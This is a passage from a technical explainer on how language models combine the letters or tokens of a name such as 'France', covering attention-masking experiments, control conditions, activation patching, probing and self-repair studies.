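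The similarity makes these errors hard to detect from the model's internal states. Cheang and colleagues trained classifiers on LLaMA's hidden states at the final position to tell correct answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations but only 0.69 for associated ones.

This kind of error is especially common with well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so about three in ten wrong answers depended strongly on the subject. Most countries are well known. A model that gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia may rely on the letters of "Australia" as much as it relies on those of "France" to answer "Paris", and an in-group mask might lower the probability of "Sydney" just as far. The question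 would still help show where the model combines the name, but the experimenter would have to check the answer against an atlas to know whether the model had recalled a fact.

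## Separating loss of the name from general damage

If an in-group mask makes "Paris" less likely, the model may no longer be able to combine the six letters. But the mask also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, and this alone can make its answers worse. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter applies similar masks where there is no name to combine and compares the damage.

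### How a mask disturbs the model

A mask applied before the softmax moves the blocked attention to other positions, and the start token often receives much of it. This is fairly harmless because the start token's value vector is usually close to zero, so attention to it adds almost nothing to a head's output, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes this attention as an approximate "no-op" that lets a head leave the hidden state nearly unchanged when it has nothing to add. Masking the start token itself is riskier, because removing it can substantially degrade models that rely on it, according to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

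In the earlier example, blocking the letters raised the start token's share of one head's attention from 0.5 to 0.625. The share that contributes to the output fell from 0.5 to 0.375, so the head's output shrank. But in a head that gives 90% of its attention to the earlier letters, blocking them makes every other weight ten times as large. Heads like this probably do much of the combining. If so, the mask disturbs the model most in the same heads where it removes the most information about the name.

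Later layers then receive hidden states that perhaps no real text could produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that models can respond erratically to such states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural states. It uses constructed examples to show that these states can activate normally hidden pathways and still give the result the experimenter expected. In the France question, a strange vector at the "e" might make the model fall back on well-known capitals even if the letters elsewhere still identified the country. "Paris" would become less likely, as predicted, but because of the strange vector rather than the loss of the name.

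### What plausible answers rule out

Yang and colleagues answered the objection that their mask might disrupt the whole model by noting that the masked model still produced plausible capitals instead of nonsense, which rules out a collapse. The mask also did more than flatten the original distribution, since flattening would have kept "paris" and "Par" ahead of "Rome".

But plausible answers do not rule out subtler damage, because a model that had combined the letters but then failed to retrieve the capital would probably also answer with other capitals.

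A model can also seem to work almost normally while random damage changes the behaviour under study. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a small model that chooses among answer options, each with a name and a one-sentence description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name despite its wrong description. They then replaced the outputs of 80 of the model's 448 attention heads, chosen at random, with average values. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90.3% to 85.2%, but the rate of following misplaced names also fell, from 75.0% to 66.8%. An experimenter who had chosen the same heads for a reason might have concluded from this second drop that they were involved in reading names.

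Yang and colleagues do not report masking another word or random links. Their closest control is the mask that starts in a late layer, which reduces accuracy much less. But any disturbance it causes also has fewer layers to grow through.

### Controls for the France question

The table lists six controls, roughly in order of value. Each uses the same layers, heads and treatment of self-links as the original mask, apart from the change described.

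| Control | Result that would count against the aggregation reading |
|---|---|
| The same mask on another six-letter word | "Paris" falls about as far as with "France" masked |
| Fifteen random links at similar distances | Most random sets lower "Paris" about as far |
| Two countries in the prompt, only one masked | The other country's capital becomes just as unlikely |
| A question that does not need the country | Its answer also becomes much less likely |
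| "France" as a single token | Blocking its attention to itself lowers "Paris" about as far as the original mask |
| Normal attention outputs restored at the "e" alone | "Paris" stays unlikely |

One control masks a word other than the name. This word should have six letters, so that the mask has the same shape, and the answer should not depend on it. No word in the question qualifies, because the only other long word is "capital", which the model needs. Starting the prompt with "Please tell me" adds a suitable word, since the letters of "Please" also have fifteen links between them. Masking "capital" is still useful as a separate test. If the model loses the information from this word but keeps the country, it should give other answers connected with France, such as "Lyon" or "Europe". If it gives "Rome" and "Berlin" instead, those answers do not specifically indicate that the country has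 been lost.

Khan and colleagues found a clear contrast between blocking attention to names and blocking other attention links in Laya, a model that scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced how often the model followed a misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2% of cases. Blocking any one of six other groups of links, such as those from the markers to the text that the question was about, changed the rate by no more than 5.9 points in any window of four layers. That text contained more than ten times as many tokens as a marker's own option, so the number of blocked links cannot explain the difference. Laya has only 421 million parameters and the questions were synthetic, so the contrast may be less clear in a larger model on real text.

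**Random links.** Each random set should have the same mix of distances as the fifteen links inside "France", where five join neighbouring letters, four span a distance of two, three a distance of three, two a distance of four and one a distance of five. The random links should avoid both the name and the start token. A single set could be unusually harmful or harmless, so the experimenter should draw at least twenty sets.

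Two masks can block the same number of links but remove very different amounts of attention. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, instead compares the removal of a component with changes of equal size at the same position that are unrelated to what the component computed. One version takes the change caused by the removal and alters only the signs of its numbers. For the France question, the experimenter could record how the mask changes the hidden state at the "e", flip the signs of randomly chosen entries in that change, and add the result at the same position in an unmasked run. If "Paris" fell as far as it did under the mask, the size of the change would be enough to explain the loss.

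The prompt "What are the capitals of France and Norway? The first is" tests recall of France's capital. Adding "Paris and the second is" to the end tests recall of Norway's instead. Masking only "France" should make "Paris" unlikely in the first prompt but leave "Oslo" likely in the second. Masking only "Norway", which also has six letters, should do the reverse. General damage is unlikely to produce both results.

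The order of the countries matters. If a country is named before the masked one, its letters cannot attend to later text, so their hidden states do not change, and the model's answer for that country tests only whether the positions after the names still work. A country named after the masked one is a harder test because its letters can attend to the disturbed letters. If the model answers "Oslo" for France, it has probably used the other country, Norway, instead, which would suggest that the name was lost rather than that the masking caused general damage.

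Answering "What is the first letter of France?" requires the letters of the name but not the country it refers to, so "F" should remain likely when the mask is applied. Without the mask, the model should be about as confident in "F" as it is in "Paris" when asked for the capital, because a damaged model may still answer an easy question correctly while failing a harder one.

Khan and colleagues tested the same mask on questions that required the option names and on questions that did not. When the descriptions were available, preventing the markers from attending to the names in every layer lowered accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.3%. Without the descriptions, the same mask lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 12.7%. The mask therefore removed access to the names without generally impairing the model.

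When "France" is left intact as a single token, the narrower in-group mask has nothing to block, so the output must not change. The wider mask still stops the token from attending to itself, so applying it here shows how much harm blocking self-attention does alone.

In the masked run, the experimenter replaces the attention output at some of the letters with the output from the unmasked run. Doing this for all six letters in every masked layer reproduces the unmasked run exactly, so it only checks the code. Restoring only the "e" is more informative, because the "e" then has its normal hidden states while the "r", "a", "n" and "c" remain disturbed. If the model answers "Paris" again, the loss came from information that the mask kept from the "e". If it doesn't, either the model also needs information combined at the other letters, or their disturbed states are interfering with later positions.

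### Replacing the blocked information

Instead of removing the contribution of the earlier letters, an experimenter can replace it with a typical one. The contribution that the "e" receives from them for a name $x$ has two parts:

$$u(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average contribution across many six-letter names, and $\delta(x)$ is what distinguishes this name from the others. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, for whole attention heads, that setting an output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only $\delta(x)$. An attention mask resembles setting the output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

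With the average in place, the "e" still receives roughly the kind of input it usually gets after five letters, but nothing specific to France. If "Paris" falls about as far as it does under the mask, the loss of $\mu$ is unlikely to have caused the original drop. If it falls much less, much of the original drop came from removing something that all names share.

The choice of replacement matters more for some methods than for others. *Thinking Sparks!* found that the practical versions of averaging often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads. By contrast, the search for backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* worked about equally well with zeros, averages and two other replacements.

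Another option is to make a head attend equally to every permitted position, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does to test attention heads. This would not replace the mask for the France question, because the letters could still exchange information, but it would show whether the head needs to choose among them.

### Subtracting the effect of a control

Suppose an experimenter adds "Please tell me" to the France question and measures the log-odds of "Paris" in four runs. The numbers in this example are invented.

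| Masked word | Log-odds of "Paris" | Probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 0.9997 | |
| "Please" | 7.0 | 0.9991 | 1.0 |
| "France" | −1.0 | 0.269 | 9.0 |
| Both | −2.1 | 0.109 | 10.1 |

Subtracting the control effect from the name effect gives

$$9.0 - 1.0 = 8.0$$

Masking "France" lowers the log-odds of "Paris" by about 9 nats, while masking a word of the same length that the answer does not need lowers them by about 1 nat. General damage could therefore account for about a ninth of the fall. The other 8 nats, a factor of about 3,000 in the odds, are specific to the name, but the subtraction does not show whether the model lost the name's identity or something else that only names require.

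Suppose that masking "Please" had lowered the log-odds by 6.0 instead. The difference between the two masks' effects would shrink to 3.0 nats, and two thirds of the fall under the name mask could be general damage. But the name mask would lower the probability of "Paris" by 73 percentage points and the control would lower it by only 12, to 0.88, so the effect would still look specific to the name. The subtraction should therefore use log-odds.

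Subtraction also assumes that neither kind of damage changes the size of the other. The run with both words masked tests this, and its fall of 10.1 in the table is close to the 10.0 expected from adding the separate effects. If the fall were 14, each mask would be making the other more harmful, and the difference of 8.0 would be hard to interpret. Such interactions are a real possibility when the changes are large. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues on copying internal states between runs, which found that interactions grew with the distance between the original and the copied state.

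The control also has to disturb the model enough to be a fair comparison. If the letters of "Please" barely attend to one another, blocking that attention will do little even if the model is sensitive to masks. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, the intervention itself was too weak. They deleted the direction that encoded the right option name from Laya's hidden states, and the model followed misplaced names as often as before. However, the deletion changed the score difference between the competing options by only 0.11 on average, less than the 0.20 from deleting a random direction, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used that direction. For the France question, the report should therefore give the amount of attention that each mask blocks and how much the hidden states change as a result.

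### When other parts compensate

Blocking links may have only a small effect even if they play a large role, because later parts of the model may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. In one example, after they replaced the output of layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score.

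Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models running on ordinary text, and compared each head's direct contribution to the right token's score with how much the score actually fell. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and the score sometimes rose after a head was removed.

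Part of this repair happens without a backup component, because models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before computing the output scores. Removing a head's output tends to make the hidden state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose the right token has a score of 15 and the amplification is 2%. That adds 0.3, which offsets most of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this figure as rough. They suggest holding the scaling factor fixed or not replacing the head's output with zeros, since zeros change the size of the hidden state most.

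Later work casts doubt on whether the remaining components take over the role of a removed one. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3, which can look like compensation even though the neuron hasn't taken over the head's role. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that push scores down explained 39% of self-repair in a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small.

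*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this is the general explanation. Instead of deleting a signal outright, the experiment weakened or reversed it by degrees while four models judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should show a threshold. But for 68 of the 81 later components tested, the contribution changed along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

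Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, 1 in the normal run and 0 when the signal is absent, and "own" is the component's contribution without the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means that the component opposes the signal even in an undamaged model, as 52 of the 68 components did. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined, far less than expected from Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

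Similar opposition occurs in ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and adjusts the correction to the size of that contribution. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which include those where models seem to combine letters. If a mask stops layer 3 from adding something that layer 4 would have partly removed, the final answer may change less than layer 3's contribution would suggest.

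None of these studies measured how well a model repairs a name whose letters cannot interact. McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, measured direct contributions to the answer, which come mainly from later layers. Early layers influence the answer almost entirely through the layers above them. The 70% figure therefore does not justify scaling up the result of an in-group mask.

Competing information can also hide a working route without any repair. Khan and colleagues trained a second version of Laya partly on questions with altered option names, so that it learned to rely on the descriptions. It followed a misplaced name in only 11.2% of cases, and blocking the links to the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered this to 4.7%, so the links seemed almost unused. But blocking the links to the descriptions in the same layers instead raised the rate to 55.9%, which shows that the model was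 still using the names and that the descriptions had been outweighing them.

So if an in-group mask barely changes "Paris", the experimenter should combine it with the previously described masks on later text before concluding that the letters do not need to interact.

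## Comparing masking with other evidence

Masking shows what happens when attention cannot move information between the tokens of a name. Other methods leave attention unmasked and copy hidden states between runs, try to decode the name from them, or raise and lower the activations of single neurons. Each method can mislead differently, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence than another masking experiment.

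### Copying states between runs

The most detailed comparison comes from Busigin and Pinter, who used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to see what that state carries. Their main experiments used Llama 2-7B, whose 32 layers they count from 0. They took English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, cut each one in two, and gave the model the two pieces with no other text. They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the one that the model computes for the intact word:

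$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter read both states at layer 30, just before the final layer reshapes them to predict the next token.

Canonicity depends on where a word is split. When the model receives "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it predicts nearly the same next tokens as for the intact word. When it receives "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". Canonicity tracks the model's predictions, though imperfectly. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

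Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed splits that shared a piece with them. This gave them more than 6,000 pairs of each of the two kinds below, with canonicity shown in brackets.

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | The first piece, which reaches the last position only through attention |
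| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | The last piece, which is already at the last position |

"France" and "Greece" would make a similar pair when split into letters. Both have six letters and end in "ce", so any difference between the final "e"s must come from earlier letters.

For each pair, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. They let the rest of the failed run continue as usual and measured how closely it came to resemble the successful word. If "err" and "or" received a state from "po" and "or", for example, they compared the result with the intact word "poor". With $c$ as this similarity, the score is

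$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

When the pair shared the last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap to the successful run's 0.91. This was the largest effect of any single component. The best MLP layer closed 28%.

The result reversed when the pair shared the first piece. The layer 1 attention outputs were then almost the same in both runs. Copying them closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

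### Attention carries a signal and the MLP combines it

Attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. The paired words can separate these two steps, but an in-group mask cannot, because blocking attention also keeps that information from the MLP.

Three attention heads carry most of the signal from attention, but their output barely resembles the intact word's input vector (cosine similarity 0.053). Copying the output of the strongest head closed 17% of the gap, and copying the other two together closed 7%, but copying all three closed 39%. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is another reason to block all heads at once.

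Busigin and Pinter also ran several checks that a masking experiment needs. When they copied the layer 1 attention output, the share of failed splits with the same top prediction as the intact word rose from 3.5% to 27.6%. For successful splits, the share was 60.4%. Copying the output from an unrelated word gave only 3.9%, so the benefit did not come from simply replacing a bad state with a better-formed one.

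Busigin and Pinter also tested whether layer 1 attention does the same thing between any two neighbouring tokens. They built 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences and paired those that shared their last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". An ordinary sequence has no single-token form, so they measured similarity to the source run's final state instead. Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to rebuilding words, although "the" and "a" give the model little to combine with "cat". Fixed expressions such as "hot dog" would be a harder comparison.

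Busigin and Pinter found a smooth response when they scaled the MLP's output, but this is less conclusive evidence against a discrete lookup in the MLP. Even if the MLP retrieved a complete word vector from storage, gradually increasing that vector's strength could have a gradual effect. A more informative test would scale the MLP's input by slowly strengthening the signal from the first piece, and check whether the output jumps from one word to another.

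Patching shares a weakness with masking, because no real text would produce a state from "poor" inside a run on "error". But general damage, which can make a mask look effective by lowering performance, is unlikely to make a patched run resemble one particular word.

### Longer words and other models

To see how many layers it takes to combine the pieces of longer words, Busigin and Pinter copied the whole hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time. In Llama 2-7B, the state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap for two-piece words. Six-piece words, with as many pieces as "France" has letters, took until layer 6. The distance between pieces also mattered. Three-piece words took until layer 5 when the first piece differed, but only until layer 3 when the middle one did.

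The middle pieces of a word pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states of all the middle pieces with those from a failed split, canonicity fell by up to 9% for words in three pieces and 21% for words in five. For words in five pieces, the drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each middle piece alone, so the middle pieces can partly compensate for one another. Blocking single links between the letters of "France" could likewise make each link look unimportant, which is a good reason to block all fifteen together.

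In all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, attention carried the signal and the MLP combined it, but the depth varied from model to model. The table gives the first layer at which copying the hidden state closed 80% of the gap.

| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
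| Learned absolute | 5 | 5 to 10 | 8 to 14 | 11 to 17 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. With learned absolute encoding, each position has its own vector, and the model has to compute from two of these vectors whether one token comes just before another. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this takes extra layers, but they have not tested the explanation.

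Position encoding is a plausible cause. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, yet GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, needed until layer 1 to combine a name split into two pieces, while GPT-Neo, which has learned positions, needed until layer 5. GPT-J is also larger, but size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the much smaller Pythia-410M has rotary encoding and needed only until layer 3. Layer numbers from GPT-2, which has learned positions, are therefore a poor guide to where a newer model combines a name.

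The main limit of this study is that it covers only words with a single-token form, such as "France" but not "Mandelbrot". Busigin and Pinter say they cannot tell whether words and names that always take several tokens go through the same process.

### Reading the word from the hidden state

Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for each of the two kinds of word. For words that they had split artificially, they checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closer to the intact word's input vector than to any other token's. In Llama 2-7B, this was true in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When a typo had broken a word into several tokens, the correct word was the closest match in at least one layer in 66% of cases.

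A word that always takes several tokens has no input vector of its own. Kaplan and colleagues therefore inserted the hidden state of its last token into a new prompt to repeat the word, and checked whether the model wrote out all the tokens. It did so for 64% of words with states from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with a state from at least one layer. It never did so for the other 22.6%, perhaps because it had not combined their tokens, or had combined them in a form that it could not use as an input.

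The attention measurements fit the patching results. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, then this attention fell by up to about 90%. Single-token words also attended to the token before them in those early layers, but much less.

In their test on the capitals of countries with split names, they also removed the MLP updates that resembled the country's full name. These updates occurred in only about 5% of layers, but removing them lowered accuracy from 88% to 41%. Removing the same number of random updates lowered it to 74%, so general damage could account for 14 of the 47 points lost. The other 33 points are evidence that the model uses the rebuilt name to find the capital, and that the MLPs help rebuild it.

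*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* looked for the opposite sign, the loss of information about the original tokens. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify nearby tokens from a hidden state. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, they used one probe to predict "Wars" and another to predict "Star". They tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completed correctly.

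The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject, for identifying that token and those before it. The fall was much smaller at the first and middle tokens. One-token subjects kept nearly all the information about the token before them, so the loss seems to occur where there are several tokens to combine. Because a layer can only add to a hidden state, the layers probably add updates that cancel or outweigh the information about the original tokens. The same pattern appeared for ordinary multi-token words and in Llama-3-8b.

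This erasure is clear on average but unreliable for single names. The researchers turned it into a score and used the score to search 500 Wikipedia articles for groups of tokens that Llama-2-7b treats as units. Of the roughly 1,800 sequences they found, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the search missed more than 98% of such words and names in the articles. Erasure is also indirect evidence that the model has identified anything, because the loss of information does not show what has replaced it.

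### Names that always take several tokens

The closest match to a masking test is still a 2023 Google DeepMind study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The researchers chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. For most athletes, the last token of the surname is not enough to determine the sport, so the model has to combine it with earlier tokens.

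The researchers replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with average values, and accuracy fell only slightly. When they did the same to layer 0 or layer 1, accuracy collapsed. Averaging from layer 2 onwards resembles using a mask with a late starting layer, except that it removes input-specific information from all attention, not only attention within the name. The researchers concluded that attention in the first two layers gathers information from the name's tokens, and that the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn it into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. By layer 6, such a classifier was right about 90% of the time.

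For names of two tokens, the gathering step was close to simple addition. The researchers could replace it with a fixed vector for the first name plus a fixed vector for the surname, with only a modest loss of accuracy. But a sum alone cannot identify a person. If $f$ is any linear function of such a sum, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

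Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. A linear detector that gave both of them high scores would give the mixed names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, equally high scores on average, although there is no reason to expect a Michael Duncan to play basketball. Detecting the right combinations therefore takes a nonlinear step, which is why the MLPs are needed as well as attention.

Google DeepMind tested and rejected the simplest possibility, that a neuron fires only when both tokens are present and then supplies everything the model knows about the person. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly different from those that mattered for eight other facts about him. Later MLP layers also depended on the results of earlier ones. One neuron in layer 5 responded much more to baseball players than to others, but it represented a sport rather than a person.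 The researchers thought they had mostly failed to explain how the MLPs find the answer.

A study from April 2026 reached a more encouraging result in a different model. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single MLP neurons that give a model access to one person, place or thing. They put 200 well-known names into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. After standardizing each activation against ordinary prompts, to give $z$, they ranked the neurons by

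$$S = \frac{\text{mean}(z)^2}{\text{standard deviation}(z)}$$

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and consistently to the same name in different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the names.

They then tested whether the model uses these neurons. Reversing and tripling the activation of Barack Obama's neuron lowered a measure of how well the model recalled facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar interventions had a selective effect for 131 of the 200 names. Reversing a neuron's activation is a stronger intervention than removing it, though, because the neuron then counts against the name instead of having no effect.

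In the opposite test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average hidden state for named things, and switched on one name's neurons. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions it could answer when the name was present. With the average state alone, or with another name's neurons, the figure was 1.8%. They used the activation strength that worked best for each name, so 63.3% may be somewhat too high.

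These neurons show that the model can identify many things early, but they don't always show that it has combined the pieces of a name. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, so the neuron may be responding to that word alone. But "FBI" and its full name also usually activated the same neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts, and a shared last token can't explain those cases.

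The result also transfers poorly between models. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only 40 names passed the first test, and only 5 of those passed the second. The result therefore does not overturn Google DeepMind's finding in Pythia, which Yona and colleagues did not test. Models may differ in whether access to a name is concentrated in one neuron or spread over many.

### Where the methods disagree

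Masking and the other methods give broadly similar evidence that models begin to combine the tokens of a name in their early layers. They give different estimates of how quickly the process finishes, partly because they measure different things.

| Evidence | What it measures | Where it places the combining | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group masking, by Yang and colleagues | Whether answers depend on attention between pieces | Mainly early layers | The mask may cause other damage |
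| Patching, by Busigin and Pinter | What a copied state is enough to change | Llama 2-7B: by layer 2 for two pieces, layer 6 for six | Only words with a single-token form |
| Decoding, by Kaplan and colleagues | Whether the word can be read from the last piece | Llama 2-7B: from about layer 4, with some words much later | A word may become readable late |
| Probes, in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* | Whether the original tokens can still be read | Early layers | Does not show what replaced the tokens |
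| Athlete names, by Google DeepMind | Which layers the model needs to recall a sport | Pythia 2.8B: attention in layers 0 and 1, then MLPs in layers 2 to 6 | One kind of fact with three answers |
| Single neurons, by Yona and colleagues | Whether one neuron can control recall | Qwen2.5-7B: layers 0 to 5 | Much weaker in other models |

The results differ most clearly for Llama 2-7B. Patching suggests that the model has nearly everything it needs for a two-piece word by layer 2, but the share of artificially split words that Kaplan and colleagues could decode peaked only in the middle layers. These findings are compatible because a model can identify a word well before the word can be decoded. After a patch at layer 2, the remaining layers still run and can finish developing the word's representation.

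Masking measures nearly the same thing as patching, the layer after which the last piece no longer needs the others, so the two methods should give similar depths in the same model. For words split into six pieces in Llama 2-7B, a mask that starts at layer 7 or later should do little harm. If it did substantial harm, either the mask would be damaging something besides the combining of pieces, or canonicity would not capture everything the model needs.

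Researchers also disagree about whether the last token holds the whole name. Kaplan and colleagues found that a classifier could tell real words from shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy using the last token, but only 61% using the one before it. This supports the usual view that models combine a word's tokens at the last one. In October 2025, Morand and colleagues concluded the opposite after trying to make models write out names from the last token's hidden state.

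Without the original sentence, the three best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, mostly from states in the middle layers. As a control, Phi-2 was trained in the same way to reproduce random sequences of three tokens, and it managed only 9%. The model therefore processed names differently from arbitrary neighbouring tokens. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its number of tokens, which fits the idea that models learn to combine familiar names as units.

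The 65% is close to the 64% that Kaplan and colleagues found for multi-token words, but Morand and colleagues put more emphasis on the names that failed and on the rise to 93% with the sentence present. A model with access to the sentence can copy the spelling from it, so the rise does not show that the last token had failed to identify the person or place. Many of the failed attempts were also close in meaning to the original name.

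The successes are also open to question, because a model could predict "New York" from "York" alone, and such predictions would be right more often for frequent names. Random sequences do not control for this, because their last token gives little information about the two before it. A stricter test would use several names with the same last token, as Busigin and Pinter did with words. Their results show that, for words at least, the last position receives information about the earlier tokens.

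If token erasure leaves the last token of a name without a readable copy of the earlier tokens, a model that writes out the name must be rebuilding its spelling from what it has learned about that name. A hidden state could therefore identify Benoit Mandelbrot without containing "Mand", "el" and "bro" in directly readable form.

Even if the last token identifies the name, other tokens may too. Google DeepMind found that, for some athletes, the attention head that extracted the sport attended to the second-to-last token. The researchers suggest that the model had identified these people before their names ended, as a reader might recognize Arnold Schwarzenegger from "Arnold Schwarzeneg".

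Positions well past the last token can also carry the combined meaning. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, asked five models to remember a concept and then gave them an unrelated sentence. They built a vector for the concept from the hidden states in that sentence. They tested the method on 500 single-token words that they had cut in two, such as "air" and "port". In every model, the vector matched the correct word better than the 499 others in at least 98% of cases. Models may preserve the concept less well in ordinary text, where no prompt tells them to remember it.

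An experimenter can test the last letter of "France" by pairing the France question with the same question about "Greece". They run both questions as single characters, then copy the hidden states at the final "e" from the France run into the Greece run, at every layer. If the answer changes from "Athens" to "Paris", the states at the last letter carry enough information to determine the country. If it remains "Athens", later positions must be relying on the other five letters, and copying only the states at those letters should produce "Paris". Copying the states at all six letters must reproduce the France run exactly, because the questions are otherwise identical.

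## Moving from one query to a general claim

The masked run shows that blocking attention among the letters of a name can make a model lose most of its confidence in the right answer. The run used one model and one wording of the France question, so we can't tell from it how often this happens with other names. Even if every control and patching experiment on the question agreed, they would still cover only that name, fact and wording.

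Yang and colleagues call their single-query test a qualitative experiment. Their benchmark tests are broader, but those tests mask every word in each question, so the loss of accuracy can't be attributed to names alone.

### Why France is a favourable case

Yang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the question. It is an obvious first choice, and nothing suggests that they searched for a striking case. But even if the mask worked for only 5% of names, a researcher who tried fifty would have a 92% chance of finding at least one success.

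"France" is also a very common name, and models handle common names more reliably than rare ones. "Paris" is a likely guess for a capital, so it may keep some probability under the mask, while "Ouagadougou", the capital of Burkina Faso, would keep almost none. The drop in probability then depends on how well known the answer is as well as on the mask.

The unmasked probability was also nearly 1, so it could hardly rise, and almost any disturbance would lower it. If it had started at 0.4, a harmless disturbance could have moved it either way. A study that includes only near-certain answers will therefore find some average fall even if the mask has nothing to do with names.

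The result for the same name could differ for another relation. Several of France's neighbours also use the euro, so a hidden state that identified only western Europe might give the right currency but the wrong capital. The wording may matter too, because in "France's capital city is" no earlier words indicate that the letters spell a country's name. Nobody has reported the same test with "FRANCE", "france" or a split such as "Fra" and "nce".

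Models also differ widely. On ARC-Easy, splitting the input into characters lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 58.4 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, although Yang and colleagues found broadly similar word recovery in the two models.

### What a few successes can show

Suppose an experimenter draws names at random from a defined list. A name counts as a success if masking it lowers the log-odds of the right answer by at least 2 nats more than a control mask does. If a share $p$ of the names on the list would succeed, the chance that $n$ random names all succeed is $p^n$. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance is only 2.5%:

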